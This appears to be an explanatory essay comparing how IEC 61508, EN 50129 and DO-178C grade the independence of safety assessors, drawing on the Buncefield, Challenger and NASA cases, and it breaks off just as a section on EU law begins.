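# How IEC 61508, EN 50129 and DO-178C grade the independence of safety assessors, and how the grading could apply to frontier AI

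## What an independent safety assessor does, and why independence is graded

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. The basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation could guard against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety. Makers of functional safety systems have to show that the systems work, and technical standards specify who may judge the evidence. The commission's own standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic and programmable safety systems across industry, EN 50129 covers European railway signalling, and DO-178C covers airborne software. All three require more separation between the people who make a system and the people who check it when a failure could do more harm. Frontier AI, meaning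 the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same question of how independent from the developer the person who judges whether a model is safe enough should be.

### Four checks on one switch

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the accident, the tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly since August, and the switch did not work. Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) recounts that the switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, and that its supplier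 had not communicated this.

If a manager had asked the designer of this shutdown system some months earlier whether it was safe, the designer could probably have honestly said yes. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) reconstructs two requirements for the switch. It had to raise an alarm and signal the valve to close when the level was high, and technicians had to be able to test it. The switch could do both. The padlock was part of a separate constraint that the supplier placed on maintenance technicians, and there was a system integrator between the supplier and the depot.

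Engineers can check the designer's answer in four ways. Verification confirms that the output of each development step meets that step's requirements. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), British industry guidance from The 61508 Association that reproduces the IEC definitions, treats verification as normal quality work, such as checking drawings, completing checklists and inspecting parts. A verifier who compared the switch with the purchase order would have caught a wrong model, but would have had no padlock requirement to check if the order did not mention one.

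Validation checks whether the finished system meets its safety requirements in every respect. Someone works the lever and watches the valve close, which would expose a signal wired to the wrong valve. But the padlock mattered after the test, because without it a technician could record a pass and leave a switch that would no longer respond to rising fuel. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional institution, describes such a case at the depot, where maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked but operating staff said it didn't.

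An audit examines whether people have suitable procedures and follow them, not whether the system is safe. An auditor at Buncefield could have found that the site had fitted a new type of switch without assessing the change, and that tanks had run for months without working switches. But an auditor who checked technicians against a test procedure with no padlock step would have found that they complied fully. The site had recently evaluated its maintenance contractors, mainly on whether they wore the right protective equipment, and they scored well.

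The fourth check is functional safety assessment, which the IEC defines as an "investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety achieved". The assessor reads the results of the other checks and also asks whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failings tend to lie in areas that nobody has addressed. A check against a written requirement cannot find those failings, but an assessor can look beyond the requirements. Asking what the supplier assumed about maintenance, for example, could have led an assessor to the padlock. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

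Assessments can also miss problems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes spot checks on the main documents by one or two people, who prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. That leaves little time to notice a missing padlock. An assessment before start-up also cannot cover a switch that the site fits later, so IEC 61511, the process-industry standard derived from IEC 61508, provides for further assessments during operation and after modifications.

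Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* attributes another 20% to changes after commissioning and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged from 1995, though the regulator considers the findings still valid. If they are even roughly right, many dangerous systems would pass verification and validation because they meet their written requirements.

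### Why the designer cannot be the assessor

The designer of the Buncefield system could have run all four checks, but someone who leaves something out of a specification will usually miss it in the review too, because both rely on the same understanding of the system. NASA's software engineering handbook reports that new tools and new people found serious issues well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

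People can honestly miss flaws in their own work, and a careful colleague can often catch them. Schedule and budget pressure is harder to deal with. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the National Academies' 1993 review of Shuttle software, observed that tight deadlines should prompt more independent checking when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences. But tight deadlines combined with tight budgets can push managers to cut that checking.

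A manager may also overrule a checker who has found the fault and resisted the pressure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found the conditions for this at NASA. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of quality and reliability reported to the same executive who ran the development of the Shuttle hardware. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with the booster manufacturer on the day before the launch. During the first nine flights, engineers had recorded one anomaly in the O-rings that sealed the booster's field joints, but more than half of the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had some erosion or gas leakage. Marshall's quality director told the commission that, properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you", but his office had not assembled it.

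Reporting lines may not explain all of that. Marshall had also been losing safety staff while the flight rate rose, and an independent office with too few analysts might also have missed the trend. The commission criticised both faults, but its evidence does not separate their effects. The pattern recurred with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Goodin, in *A Silent Safety Program*, counts eight references to NASA's "silent safety program" in the report on that accident. The investigators found that it was hard for dissenting opinions to move up the hierarchy.

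### Four dimensions of independence

"Independent" can therefore mean several things. The National Academies committee distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence, and JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysian government guidance, traces the same three to the engineering standard IEEE 1012-2012. The committee's technical independence contains two conditions that can come apart: the checkers must have had no part in the development, and they must form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools. A newly hired inspector who learns the system from the developer's manuals meets the one condition and fails the other. Separating them gives four dimensions:

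- who did the work;
- who manages the assessor;
- who pays the assessor;
- whether the assessor shares the developer's assumptions.

The committee described four working arrangements, and they differ on every dimension.

| Arrangement | Who did the work | Who manages the checkers | Who pays them | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate team, usually an outside contractor | A part of the customer's organization not directly involved in development | A budget holder outside the project | Fewest |
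| Modified | A separate company | The same organization that directs the developers | The same organization that funds the developers | Some |
| Internal | A separate team in the developer's company | A different level of the company's management | The developer's company | Common culture and environment |
| Embedded | Colleagues working alongside the developers | The same level of management as the developers | The developer's company | Common checklists, procedures and meetings |

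The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The committee remarked that any independence in the embedded form comes only from the diligence and integrity of the people involved.

Funding should have its own column because an organization can change who its safety staff report to without changing who funds them. NASA did this after the Challenger accident, when it created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), a review by the US Congress's auditors, later found that safety organizations at the field centres drew over 90% of their budgets, about $124 million in all, from the projects they oversaw and from the headquarters offices supervising those projects. The safety director at Johnson Space Center wrote that "he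 who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Officials there said that the Space Station project office had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money.

NASA defended the arrangement, arguing that project managers were responsible for safety and so should pay for it, and that a central budget might tempt them to leave safety to somebody else. Safety managers at Goddard Space Flight Center said that project funding had never limited them, and the auditors found no case in which it had made oversight less effective. The auditors replied that most safety money should stay with the projects, which do the safety work, but that the small share spent on judging that work should come from elsewhere. Their argument seems stronger, though it rests on a risk that they had not seen come true.

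### Two scales of harm

IEC 61508 matches independence to harm using the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Analysts assign a SIL to a particular safety function, such as "stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover", based on the severity of the possible injury and how often people face the hazard. Lundteigen reproduces the standard's numerical bands. For a function that works continuously or is needed at least once a year, the bands give the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For a function like the Buncefield switch, which should rarely have to act, they give the probability of failure each time it is needed. The third column below converts the hourly rates into years.

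| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or high demand) | Equivalent to one failure in | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it. Railway signalling relies on it, having few other systems to share the burden.

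DO-178C assigns software a level based only on the severity of the worst aircraft failure condition the software could contribute to: catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D, and no safety effect for E. The standard attaches no failure rate to any level.

### Why assessors look at the process

That omission reflects a difficulty that readers of the SIL table can miss. Engineers can estimate from experience how fast hardware wears out, but there is no such rate for systematic faults, which are errors people make in specifying, designing, installing or maintaining a system. A wrong line of code fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault, and only then. The 61508 Association estimates that at least 90% of failures in safety functions are preventable to some degree, which makes systematic faults the larger part of the problem.

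Testing is of limited help. IEC acknowledges that these systems are usually too complex for all possible behaviour to be tested. Statistical testing can also take too long, even under generous assumptions. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, this is 300,000 hours, or under two weeks with a thousand units running in parallel. For the upper limit of SIL 4, it is 300 million hours, or 34 years with the same thousand units.

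The field experience expected in practice is well below such figures. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that a product needs 30 million hours of field experience across at least ten applications before its record counts as proof. By the formula above, 30 million faultless hours would only just reach the threshold of SIL 3. She adds that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate earlier data. The formula also understates the risk from systematic faults, because hours in which the triggering input never appears don't show what happens when it does.

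So the standards set requirements for how people build the system. IEC 61508 lists techniques for avoiding faults and requires them to be more effective as the SIL rises. For instance, documentation of each development step need only reach "low" effectiveness at SIL 1 and 2, but must reach "medium" at SIL 3 and "high" at SIL 4. This evidence is indirect. The 61508 Association suggests that work on a SIL 3 function needs something like a hundred times the effort against preventable failures that ordinary quality control involves, but admits that nobody can quantify it. It describes the judgement of whether the developers did enough as "highly subjective" and dependent on the assessor's experience of good practice. How much weight such a judgement carries therefore depends on who makes it, including their position relative to the developers, much more than it would for a measured failure rate.

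### What distance costs

The standards grade independence because more of it takes more money and time and leaves assessors less familiar with the system. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checking had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that findings arrived later the further the checkers were from the development team. Internal teams learn the system faster and cost less. Paying for full independence makes sense where an error could kill people or destroy a mission, but seems wasteful where a failure would cause only a minor injury. The three standards handle this tradeoff differently. IEC 61508 requires first an independent person, then an independent department, and then an independent organization. EN 50129 separates roles and adds an assessor whom the safety authority accepts. DO-178C specifies for each objective whether someone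 other than the author must do the checking.

Critics' strongest objection to independence is that it can leave assessors less familiar with the system, which could defeat the purpose of the assessment. An outsider who does not understand the system may approve a bad design, or raise many trivial findings against a good one, while appearing fully independent. The standards address this by making competence a separate requirement. Under IEC 61511, the plan for an assessment must consider the team's skills as well as its level of independence. The 61508 Association asks for formal evidence of competence, and for the person accountable for the result to be a recognized expert. It notes that people working outside their field are often unaware of what they do not know.

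This rule is sound because neither quality can excuse the lack of the other, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has both. In a mature industry, an outside assessor may have seen dozens of similar shutdown systems. When a system is novel, the developer may employ nearly everyone who understands it. An outside assessor can gain some of the missing knowledge through close contact with the project, and even the classical arrangement usually involves a close working relationship between checkers and developers. But assessors who work closely with developers also pick up their assumptions, and sometimes a wish to be agreeable. The association itself advises an assessor who meets a defensive team to consider being "less critical". That is odd advice for an independent judge, though it may well keep the team supplying documents.

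## IEC 61508: an independent person, department or organization

An engineer who works alongside the designer of a shutdown system may understand the system well enough to assess it but be too close to the designer to reject it. Part 4 of IEC 61508 therefore defines three degrees of independence, and two tables in clause 8 of Part 1 set the minimum degree for each assessment.

### Three degrees of separation

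An independent person is "separate and distinct from the activities and direct responsibilities" of the phase of work under assessment. An independent department is separate in the same way from the departments responsible for that phase. These definitions come from *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), safety guidance for American mines that takes its vocabulary from IEC 61508 and two other reference works. IEC (1997), the text that became the standard's first edition a year later, requires an independent organization to be separate from the main developers in its management and "other resources".

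Suppose a manufacturer with 200 staff builds an overfill shutdown like the one at Buncefield. A colleague who spent the year on another product would count as an independent person, even if she and the designer share a manager. The firm's quality department would count as an independent department if it had no hand in the design. An outside inspection company would normally count as an independent organization.

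Each degree adds one of the dimensions of independence. An independent person has done none of the work. An independent department also has its own manager, and an independent organization also has its own resources, which presumably include its budget. No degree covers shared assumptions, so a consultant who trained at the manufacturer ten years ago and still thinks as its engineers do could satisfy the strictest definition.

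An independent department can also report to the same executive as the department whose work it assesses. Marshall Space Flight Center's quality office would probably have qualified as an independent department before the Challenger accident, although its head reported to the executive who ran Shuttle hardware development.

The definitions apply to one phase of the work at a time, and clause 8 allows several people to share the assessment. Read literally, these rules let the engineer who wrote the hazard analysis assess the software while the software engineer assesses the hazard analysis, since neither would be judging their own work. But each would have a reason to be lenient with the other, and if the hazard analysis had missed something, its author would be checking the software against requirements with the same gap.

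### What clause 8 requires

Under clause 8, assessors must have access to everyone who worked on the system in any phase, and to all relevant information and equipment. They may assess the system after each phase or after several, but they must do an assessment before the hazard is present, which at an oil depot means before petrol enters the tank. They must also examine design tools such as compilers, in as much depth as the tools' effect on safety warrants.

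The standard divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. Table 4 covers phases 1 to 8, which run from the first concept through hazard analysis to the planning of installation and operation, and phases 12 to 16, which run from installation to decommissioning. In these phases, the degree of independence depends on the worst consequence of a failure. Table 5 covers the phases in which engineers specify, design and build the electronic system, where the degree of independence depends on the SIL. Neither table includes phase 11, which concerns other means of reducing risk.

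Both tables follow the same pattern, so the grid below combines them. Its entries come from the first edition, and the current edition keeps both tables.

| Worst consequence (Table 4) | SIL (Table 5) | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury, such as a temporary loss of function | 1 | Minimum | Optional | Optional |
| B: serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death | 2 | Minimum if the design is familiar | Minimum if the design is new or complex | Optional |
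| C: several deaths | 3 | Not enough | Minimum if the design is familiar | Minimum if the design is new or complex |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Not enough | Not enough | Minimum |

The four consequences are typical examples, and users have to define their own categories based on good practice in their industry. A hazard's consequence and the SIL of a safeguard against it can also fall in different rows. An explosion at a depot might kill several people, but the automatic shutdown might need only SIL 1 if other safeguards provide most of the protection. An independent person could then assess the shutdown's design, but at least an independent department would have to assess the hazard analysis.

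Having two scales avoids a circular check. Analysts work out the SIL during the early phases from their estimate of the risk. If the SIL also decided who checked those phases, a team that underestimated the risk would get a less independent check on its own estimate. The severity of the worst outcome is usually harder to understate than its likelihood, so it is a safer basis for choosing who checks them. The protection is only partial, because if the early assessment misses a SIL that is too low, the design's assessors will also be less independent.

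When one system performs several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines how independent the assessors must be. A controller that runs nine SIL 1 functions and one SIL 3 function needs assessors independent enough for SIL 3, so a manufacturer cannot lower the requirement by combining a demanding function with easier ones.

In the first edition, the minimum degrees of independence are recommendations, and a project that uses a lower degree should record its reasons, even if the table classes that degree as insufficient. A firm could therefore have its own quality department assess a SIL 4 system, write down why, and claim to have followed the clause. It would then be up to a customer, a certifier or a regulator to object. In the foreword to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the edition of Part 1 now in force,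 IEC leaves certification to independent bodies and disclaims responsibility for their services.

The tables also apply only to assessors. For verification, the first edition leaves the degree of independence to each industry's standards, and suggests that the degree might depend on the project's size, complexity and novelty. Under Part 1 alone, a close colleague of the designer could verify every step of a SIL 4 system, provided that an independent organization assessed the result.

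### When the design is new

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, and for consequences B and C, the tables offer two possible degrees and the project must settle on one. The first edition labels the alternatives HR1 and HR2, where HR stands for "highly recommended", and the current edition labels them X1 and X2. IEC listed five factors in 1997 that favour the stricter alternative:

- a lack of experience with similar designs;
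- greater complexity;
- a more novel design;
- more novel technology;
- less standardized design features.

Once the stricter degree applies, the lower one counts as not recommended.

Suppose the manufacturer has already fitted the same float switch and relay to forty tanks. The shutdown is a SIL 2 function, and an engineer from another project can assess it. Then a new customer wants a radar sensor with software that distinguishes petrol from foam. The function is still SIL 2 and closes the same valve, but nobody at the firm has built such a sensor, and the software can fail in many more ways than the relay. The firm should now give the assessment to an independent department instead of a single engineer.

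If the hazard analysis had put the shutdown at SIL 3, the float switch would have needed assessment by an independent department and the radar sensor by an independent organization. At SIL 4, both would have needed assessment by an independent organization.

Novelty therefore has the same effect on the required independence as moving up one SIL. Each SIL cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten, so an unfamiliar design needs as independent an assessor as a familiar one that must be ten times as dependable. This adjustment applies only in the middle of the scale, because SIL 4 already requires the highest degree of independence, and at SIL 1 an independent person is enough for even the newest technology.

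This rule seems reasonable because the evidence for safety is so indirect. Forty installations have tested many of the designers' assumptions about the float switch, but nothing comparable has tested their assumptions about the radar sensor, so more depends on the people who check it. This is the closest the tables come to addressing shared assumptions, but their remedy is to require a more independent assessor, which makes a fresh view more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

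Many projects are harder to classify because they mix old and new parts. The five factors only tend to favour the stricter degree of independence, and the clause sets no threshold or weighting for them. A firm that connects its old float switch to a new controller could defend either degree. At Buncefield, the independent high-level switch was of a new type but did an ordinary job. A manager who wanted the cheaper assessment could have called it familiar.

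Where no industry standard settles the level of independence, the first edition calls for a written rationale for the choice but does not assign the task to anyone. The assessment plan comes closest to settling who is responsible, because it must state how independent the assessors are, and both the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety in that phase must approve it before work starts. In its guidance on the equivalent plan for process plants, the 61508 Association suggests that either side may draft it or the two may share the work.

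So the assessor approves the degree of independence, together with the managers whose work the assessor will judge. An assessor who thinks the project needs somebody more independent can refuse to approve the plan, but may lose the job as a result. Clause 8 does not require approval from a customer or regulator, who might have less to gain from a lower degree of independence.

For newer or less tried designs, an annex to the first edition also advises more rigorous checks on competence and a closer fit between a person's past experience and the task. The project team may find no outsider who meets that standard for the radar sensor.

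In that case, the clause gives competence priority. Assessors "shall be competent", without exception, whereas a project may go below the recommended independence if it records its reasons. That order is probably right for a single assessment, since an incompetent assessor is of little use, however independent. But a developer of very new technology can then always argue that only its own people are qualified, and the clause gives an outsider no way to test that argument.

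### In-house units as independent organizations

The independent organization can be part of the same company. Under a note in the first edition, an internal organization qualifies if it is skilled in risk assessment and safety systems and its management and other resources are separate from those of the main developers. According to the same note, some companies may have to look outside even for an independent person. Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, repeats both points on a customer support page updated in May 2025.

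The warning to small firms follows from the requirement that assessors be both independent and competent. In a company with five engineers, all five may have worked on the shutdown system, and the other employees may not be competent to judge it. The firm would then have to hire an outsider even at SIL 1. A large industrial group might have dozens of assessors in a separate division and could use them even at SIL 4.

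Applied strictly, the note's two conditions would have excluded two arrangements that have caused trouble, even though the note looks like a loophole for large companies. Marshall's quality office would have failed the condition on management. The safety organizations at NASA's field centres depended on project money, so they would have failed the condition on resources, if "resources" includes money.

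But an in-house unit's management is never completely separate, because all reporting lines in a company meet at the top. A chief executive who has promised a delivery date can put pressure on both the developers and the assessors. The note does not specify how high up the lines may meet, so a unit that reports to a safety committee of the board and one that reports to the director of operations could both claim to qualify.

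Outside assessors have reasons to please the developer, who usually chooses and pays them. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), an article by a consultant at the testing and certification company, offers clients help with planning their assessments and finding gaps in their organization. The company also offers to serve as the independent organization for SIL 3 and above. Selling both services need not break any rule, since the advice is about arranging the assessment rather than designing the system. Still, an assessor who hopes for another contract may be under more pressure than a salaried one whose budget the project does not control.

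Assessors can also lose their independence during an assessment. Stuart Nunns of ABB, an automation company that sells both safety controllers and assessments, warns in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that project teams may draw assessors into discussions of detailed fixes, costs and deadlines. He recommends a written code of conduct under which assessors give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. Such a code would help both in-house and outside assessors, but it relies on them to notice when giving advice has become involvement in the project.

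Customers may insist on an outside assessor even if the note permits an internal one. Lundteigen reports that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, certified ABB's safety controller, though ABB has its own assessors. A buyer choosing between rival controllers has little reason to accept a maker's assurance that its assessors are separate enough.

On balance, the note's rule is sound but weakly enforced. The note correctly gives separate management and funding more weight than which company employs the assessor. It becomes a loophole when the company that benefits from the exception alone decides whether its unit qualifies. An outside certifier could close most of that loophole by asking who sets the unit's budget, who can dismiss its head, and whether its assessors expect to return to project work.

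### From the first edition to the current one

IEC published the second edition of Part 1 in April 2010, replacing the 1998 edition. The titles of the two tables are almost the same in both editions. The visible difference is that Table 5 covered only phase 9 in the first edition and covers phases 9 and 10 in the second.

Despite that change, Table 5 still covers much the same work. In the first edition, phase 9 included everything from writing the safety requirements for the electronic system to building and testing it. The second edition gives the requirements their own phase, as the 61508 Association's list of phases and clauses shows, and moves design and construction to phase 10.

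Nunns also credits the revised standard with stricter rules for assessments, including a clear definition of their scope and a duty to examine suppliers' claims. Reports must identify the exact item, refer to the evidence and list the conditions the assessors assumed.

The rule on independence has moved from paragraph 8.2.12 to 8.2.18, though Omron's support page still cites the old number. Intertek's article describes the current rule as a progression that matches the table above. Separating roles inside the company may be enough at lower SILs, and an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may fail at SIL 3. At SIL 3, the article emphasizes outside organizations more than the first edition does, which accepts an independent department for a familiar design. Intertek sells outside assessments, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing them.

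The same article suggests that many engineers still do not know the rule well. Attendees at a recent training course were unsure about independence at higher SILs, and companies often discover the problem late, when the assessors are already part of the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. This is one trainer's impression, not a survey, but projects can easily break the rule by accident because it is much harder to satisfy once work is under way.

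In her course text, revised in July 2026, Lundteigen still describes the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as current. She adds that it does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. IEC and the International Organization for Standardization are developing a separate standard for that use, based on a document they published in 2024.

### Mines and process plants

The minimum degrees of independence apply unless an industry's own international standard sets different ones. Guidance for some industries follows the grading much more closely than guidance for others.

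The American mining guidance follows IEC 61508 closely. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) developed the guidance with the federal mine safety regulator, and mining companies, equipment makers and state inspectors reviewed it. Sammarco and Fries keep the terms "independent person" and "independent department" and link the recommended degree of independence to the SIL. They treat assessment by an outside body as a possibility. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any law.

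Its main adaptation is to assess safety in stages. A preliminary assessment, before or during development, checks only whether the right procedures are in place. A full assessment then examines the product and its safety documents, and periodic follow-ups check whether the machine is still as safe after repairs and design changes. The preliminary assessment requires the same degree of independence as the SIL requires elsewhere, so a manufacturer cannot use its own designers for the early check and bring in an independent assessor only at the end. The manufacturer's internal assessments are separate and are reported to its own management.

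Programmable electronics were still an emerging technology in mines in 2003, and Sammarco and Fries note that they fail differently from the mechanical and hard-wired systems miners knew. Under IEC 61508, that novelty alone would have favoured the stricter degree of independence for many mining systems at SIL 2 and SIL 3.

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, departs much further from the parent standard. According to Nunns, it takes a more relaxed approach in which neither the consequences of failure nor the SIL affects the required independence. It is also less rigid about separating departments and organizations. Assessment planners must still consider the team's independence, but they have no table specifying how much is enough. The 61508 Association's sample checklist for the first assessment has one question on the subject, which is whether the team has "sufficient independence"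 for verification, validation and assessment.

The association points out that the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment, though managers still need some equivalent way to show that they have controlled the risks.

The difference between IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 matters because both can apply to parts of the same shutdown system. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers use IEC 61508 to certify their products, while plant owners and system integrators use IEC 61511. An independent organization may therefore have assessed the controller in a SIL 3 function, while the assessors of the complete installation needed far less separation from the people who built it. The padlock problem at Buncefield arose between companies, so a more independent assessment of the switch alone might not have found it.

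The looser rule can reasonably be defended, though the defence seems weakest at SIL 3, where one undetected mistake can kill several people and an outside assessor costs little compared with the plant. The 61508 Association emphasizes that a plant owner has a legal duty of care and faces severe penalties for negligence, so the owner has its own reasons to want an honest assessment. A fixed table might also force the owner to use an outsider who does not know the plant. But the operators at Buncefield had legal duties too, and they still ran tanks for months without working switches.

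An owner can still choose to apply the stricter tables. Nunns advises companies to decide at the start which standard their assessments will follow. The choice may depend on which standard their other safety procedures follow, what a certifier requires, how separate their departments are, and how many competent people they have in-house. A company with few competent people therefore has a reason to prefer the looser standard, although it may also most need an outsider to find its mistakes.

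## EN 50129: separate roles and an assessor accepted by the safety authority

IEC 61508 lets a developer's managers and the assessor decide how independent the assessor should be. In European railway signalling, someone outside the supplier takes part in that decision. The signalling standard, EN 50129, also grades independence differently, because as the SIL rises it tightens the rules for people inside the project but not the rules for the assessor's position.

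EN 50129, cited here from the Dutch printing of the 2018 edition, NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), covers the electronic system as a whole and its hardware. Its companion standard for software is EN 50716, published by the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) as *Railway Applications* (2023). Both add a class called Basic Integrity below SIL 1. In EN 50129, it applies to safety-related functions that are allowed to fail more often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

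### Five roles in a signalling project

An interlocking is the equipment at a junction that holds a signal at red until the points are locked and no conflicting route is open. Five roles share the work of building one and showing that it is safe:

- The project manager runs the project.
- The designer turns the requirements into a design.
- The verifier carries out verification, which here includes checking that the hazard analyses are correct.
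- The validator carries out validation, and also checks that the interlocking suits the place where it will work and that manufacturing, installation, maintenance and operation will not undermine the design.
- The assessor judges whether the others followed the standard, whether their safety process worked, and whether the interlocking is fit for its purpose.

The first four form the project team, and the assessor is not part of it. EN 50716 further divides the software work into separate roles for managing requirements, writing code, testing and controlling versions. CENELEC keeps roles apart so that people in different roles are less likely to share a misconception, and so that those who judge safety do not face pressure from colleagues, superiors or commercial interests.

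The table shows which arrangements the two standards allow. "System" refers to EN 50129 and "software" to EN 50716 where they differ.

| Arrangement | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer verifies or validates the same system | No | No | No |
| The project manager is also the validator | Software: no. System: no express rule | Software: no. System: no express rule | No |
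| One person both verifies and validates | Software: yes. System: yes, if another competent person reviews the results | Software: yes. System: yes, if another competent person reviews the results | Software: yes, if another validator reviews the verification. System: yes, if another competent person reviews the results |
| The designer is the tester of the same software component | Yes | No | No |
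| The verifier reports to the project manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The validator reports to the project manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assessor reports to the project manager or belongs to the project team | No | No | No |
| The assessor works for the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software rules in EN 50716 are stricter in some places and looser in others. At every integrity level, they forbid anyone who manages requirements, designs the software or writes code from supervising a validator or reporting to one. They also let one person hold several roles unless a rule forbids the combination. A project manager in a small firm could therefore write some of the code for a SIL 1 system, but the validator could then no longer report to her.

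Despite the ban on designers testing their own components, a verifier or validator may accept tests that the designer specified and ran if the tests are fully documented and the report explains why they were acceptable.

At Basic Integrity, EN 50716 requires no assessor, while EN 50129 has the assessor check the process only up to the point where analysts assign the SIL. This check is sensible because if analysts wrongly put a dangerous function in the lowest class, nobody would assess the rest of the work on it.

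### What changes with the SIL

Only one of EN 50129's rules on roles changes between SIL 1 and SIL 4. From SIL 3 upwards, the validator may not report to the project manager. EN 50716 has the same rule and adds a review by a second validator, as shown in the table.

The change matters because validators can delay a project. Under EN 50716, the validator must agree or disagree with each software release, and the project manager needs the validator's agreement to merge or drop a development step. The validator may report to that manager at SIL 2 but not at SIL 3, though neither standard specifies how far up the company their reporting lines must stay separate.

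The requirement for the assessor's own independence is the same from SIL 1 to SIL 4. *When is the Assessor independent?* (2008), a blog post on the railway standards, instead recommends in-house assessment for SIL 1 and 2 or simple projects, and external assessors for SIL 3 and 4 and complex projects. The post presents this as an interpretation of the 2003 edition, which its author read as barring the assessor from belonging to the project team's organization. The 2018 edition expressly allows the assessor to belong to the supplier, the infrastructure manager or the operator at any SIL.

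The blogger's scheme is reasonable as advice and resembles the grading in IEC 61508. But EN 50129 does not require an external assessor at SIL 4, so a customer who wants one has to put that in the contract.

A uniform rule adds little burden in an industry where so many functions need SIL 4 anyway. But EN 50129 looks weaker than IEC 61508 for the most dangerous functions. An in-house unit can assess a SIL 4 system under either standard, but IEC 61508 requires the unit's management and resources to be separate from the developers'. EN 50129 requires a judgement independent of the people who design, operate and maintain the system, without mentioning resources. EN 50716 requires the assessor to be "organizationally independent" but does not define the term.

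### Who accepts the assessor

EN 50129 partly compensates for this by giving an outsider a say in who the assessor is. People often describe this outsider as the safety authority, the public body that authorises the system to operate. *When is the Assessor independent?* quotes a 2006 draft guide to the standard that took this view. Under that guide, both the assessor and the evidence of the assessor's independence needed the authority's acceptance.

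The 2018 edition is less direct. Either the railway duty holder (the body accountable for running the railway) must accept the assessor in accordance with the law, or the assessor must already be accepted under the law. NEN says the standard does not define how safety authorities approve systems. An authority may therefore influence the choice of assessor through national or European rules on who can assess. It can presumably also withhold authorisation if it distrusts the assessment.

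Either version goes further than IEC 61508. The duty holder is an imperfect safeguard, since it may have promised passengers a new line by a certain date. But it will have to run trains over the junction for decades, so it has more reason than the supplier to want faults found early.

The hardest candidates to judge are the in-house assessment centres of large suppliers. The 2008 post names Siemens, Bombardier, Alstom and Alcatel as companies that had them, and reports that safety authorities often accepted them despite their low economic and organizational independence. It gives three reasons for this trust:

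- The centres know the products very well.
- The company's whole reputation depends on their integrity.
- The supplier pays external assessors too.

Product knowledge is the strongest of these reasons, but staff who have followed an interlocking for years are also more likely to share its designers' assumptions.

The argument from reputation is weaker. A supplier has a long-term interest in honest assessments, but a manager facing a penalty for late delivery this quarter may not act on it. The argument from payment shows that external assessors have a conflict of interest, but not that in-house assessors have a smaller one. An external company can lose one client and survive on the others, whereas an in-house centre has only one employer. The post has no figures on how the two kinds of assessor perform, and its account of what authorities accepted is one blogger's report from 2008.

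As with in-house units under IEC 61508, regular checks by an outsider would resolve most of these doubts. The 2006 draft guide similarly advised that assessment organizations should be accredited. EU law has since required outside checks of a closely related kind of assessor.

### The assessment body in EU law

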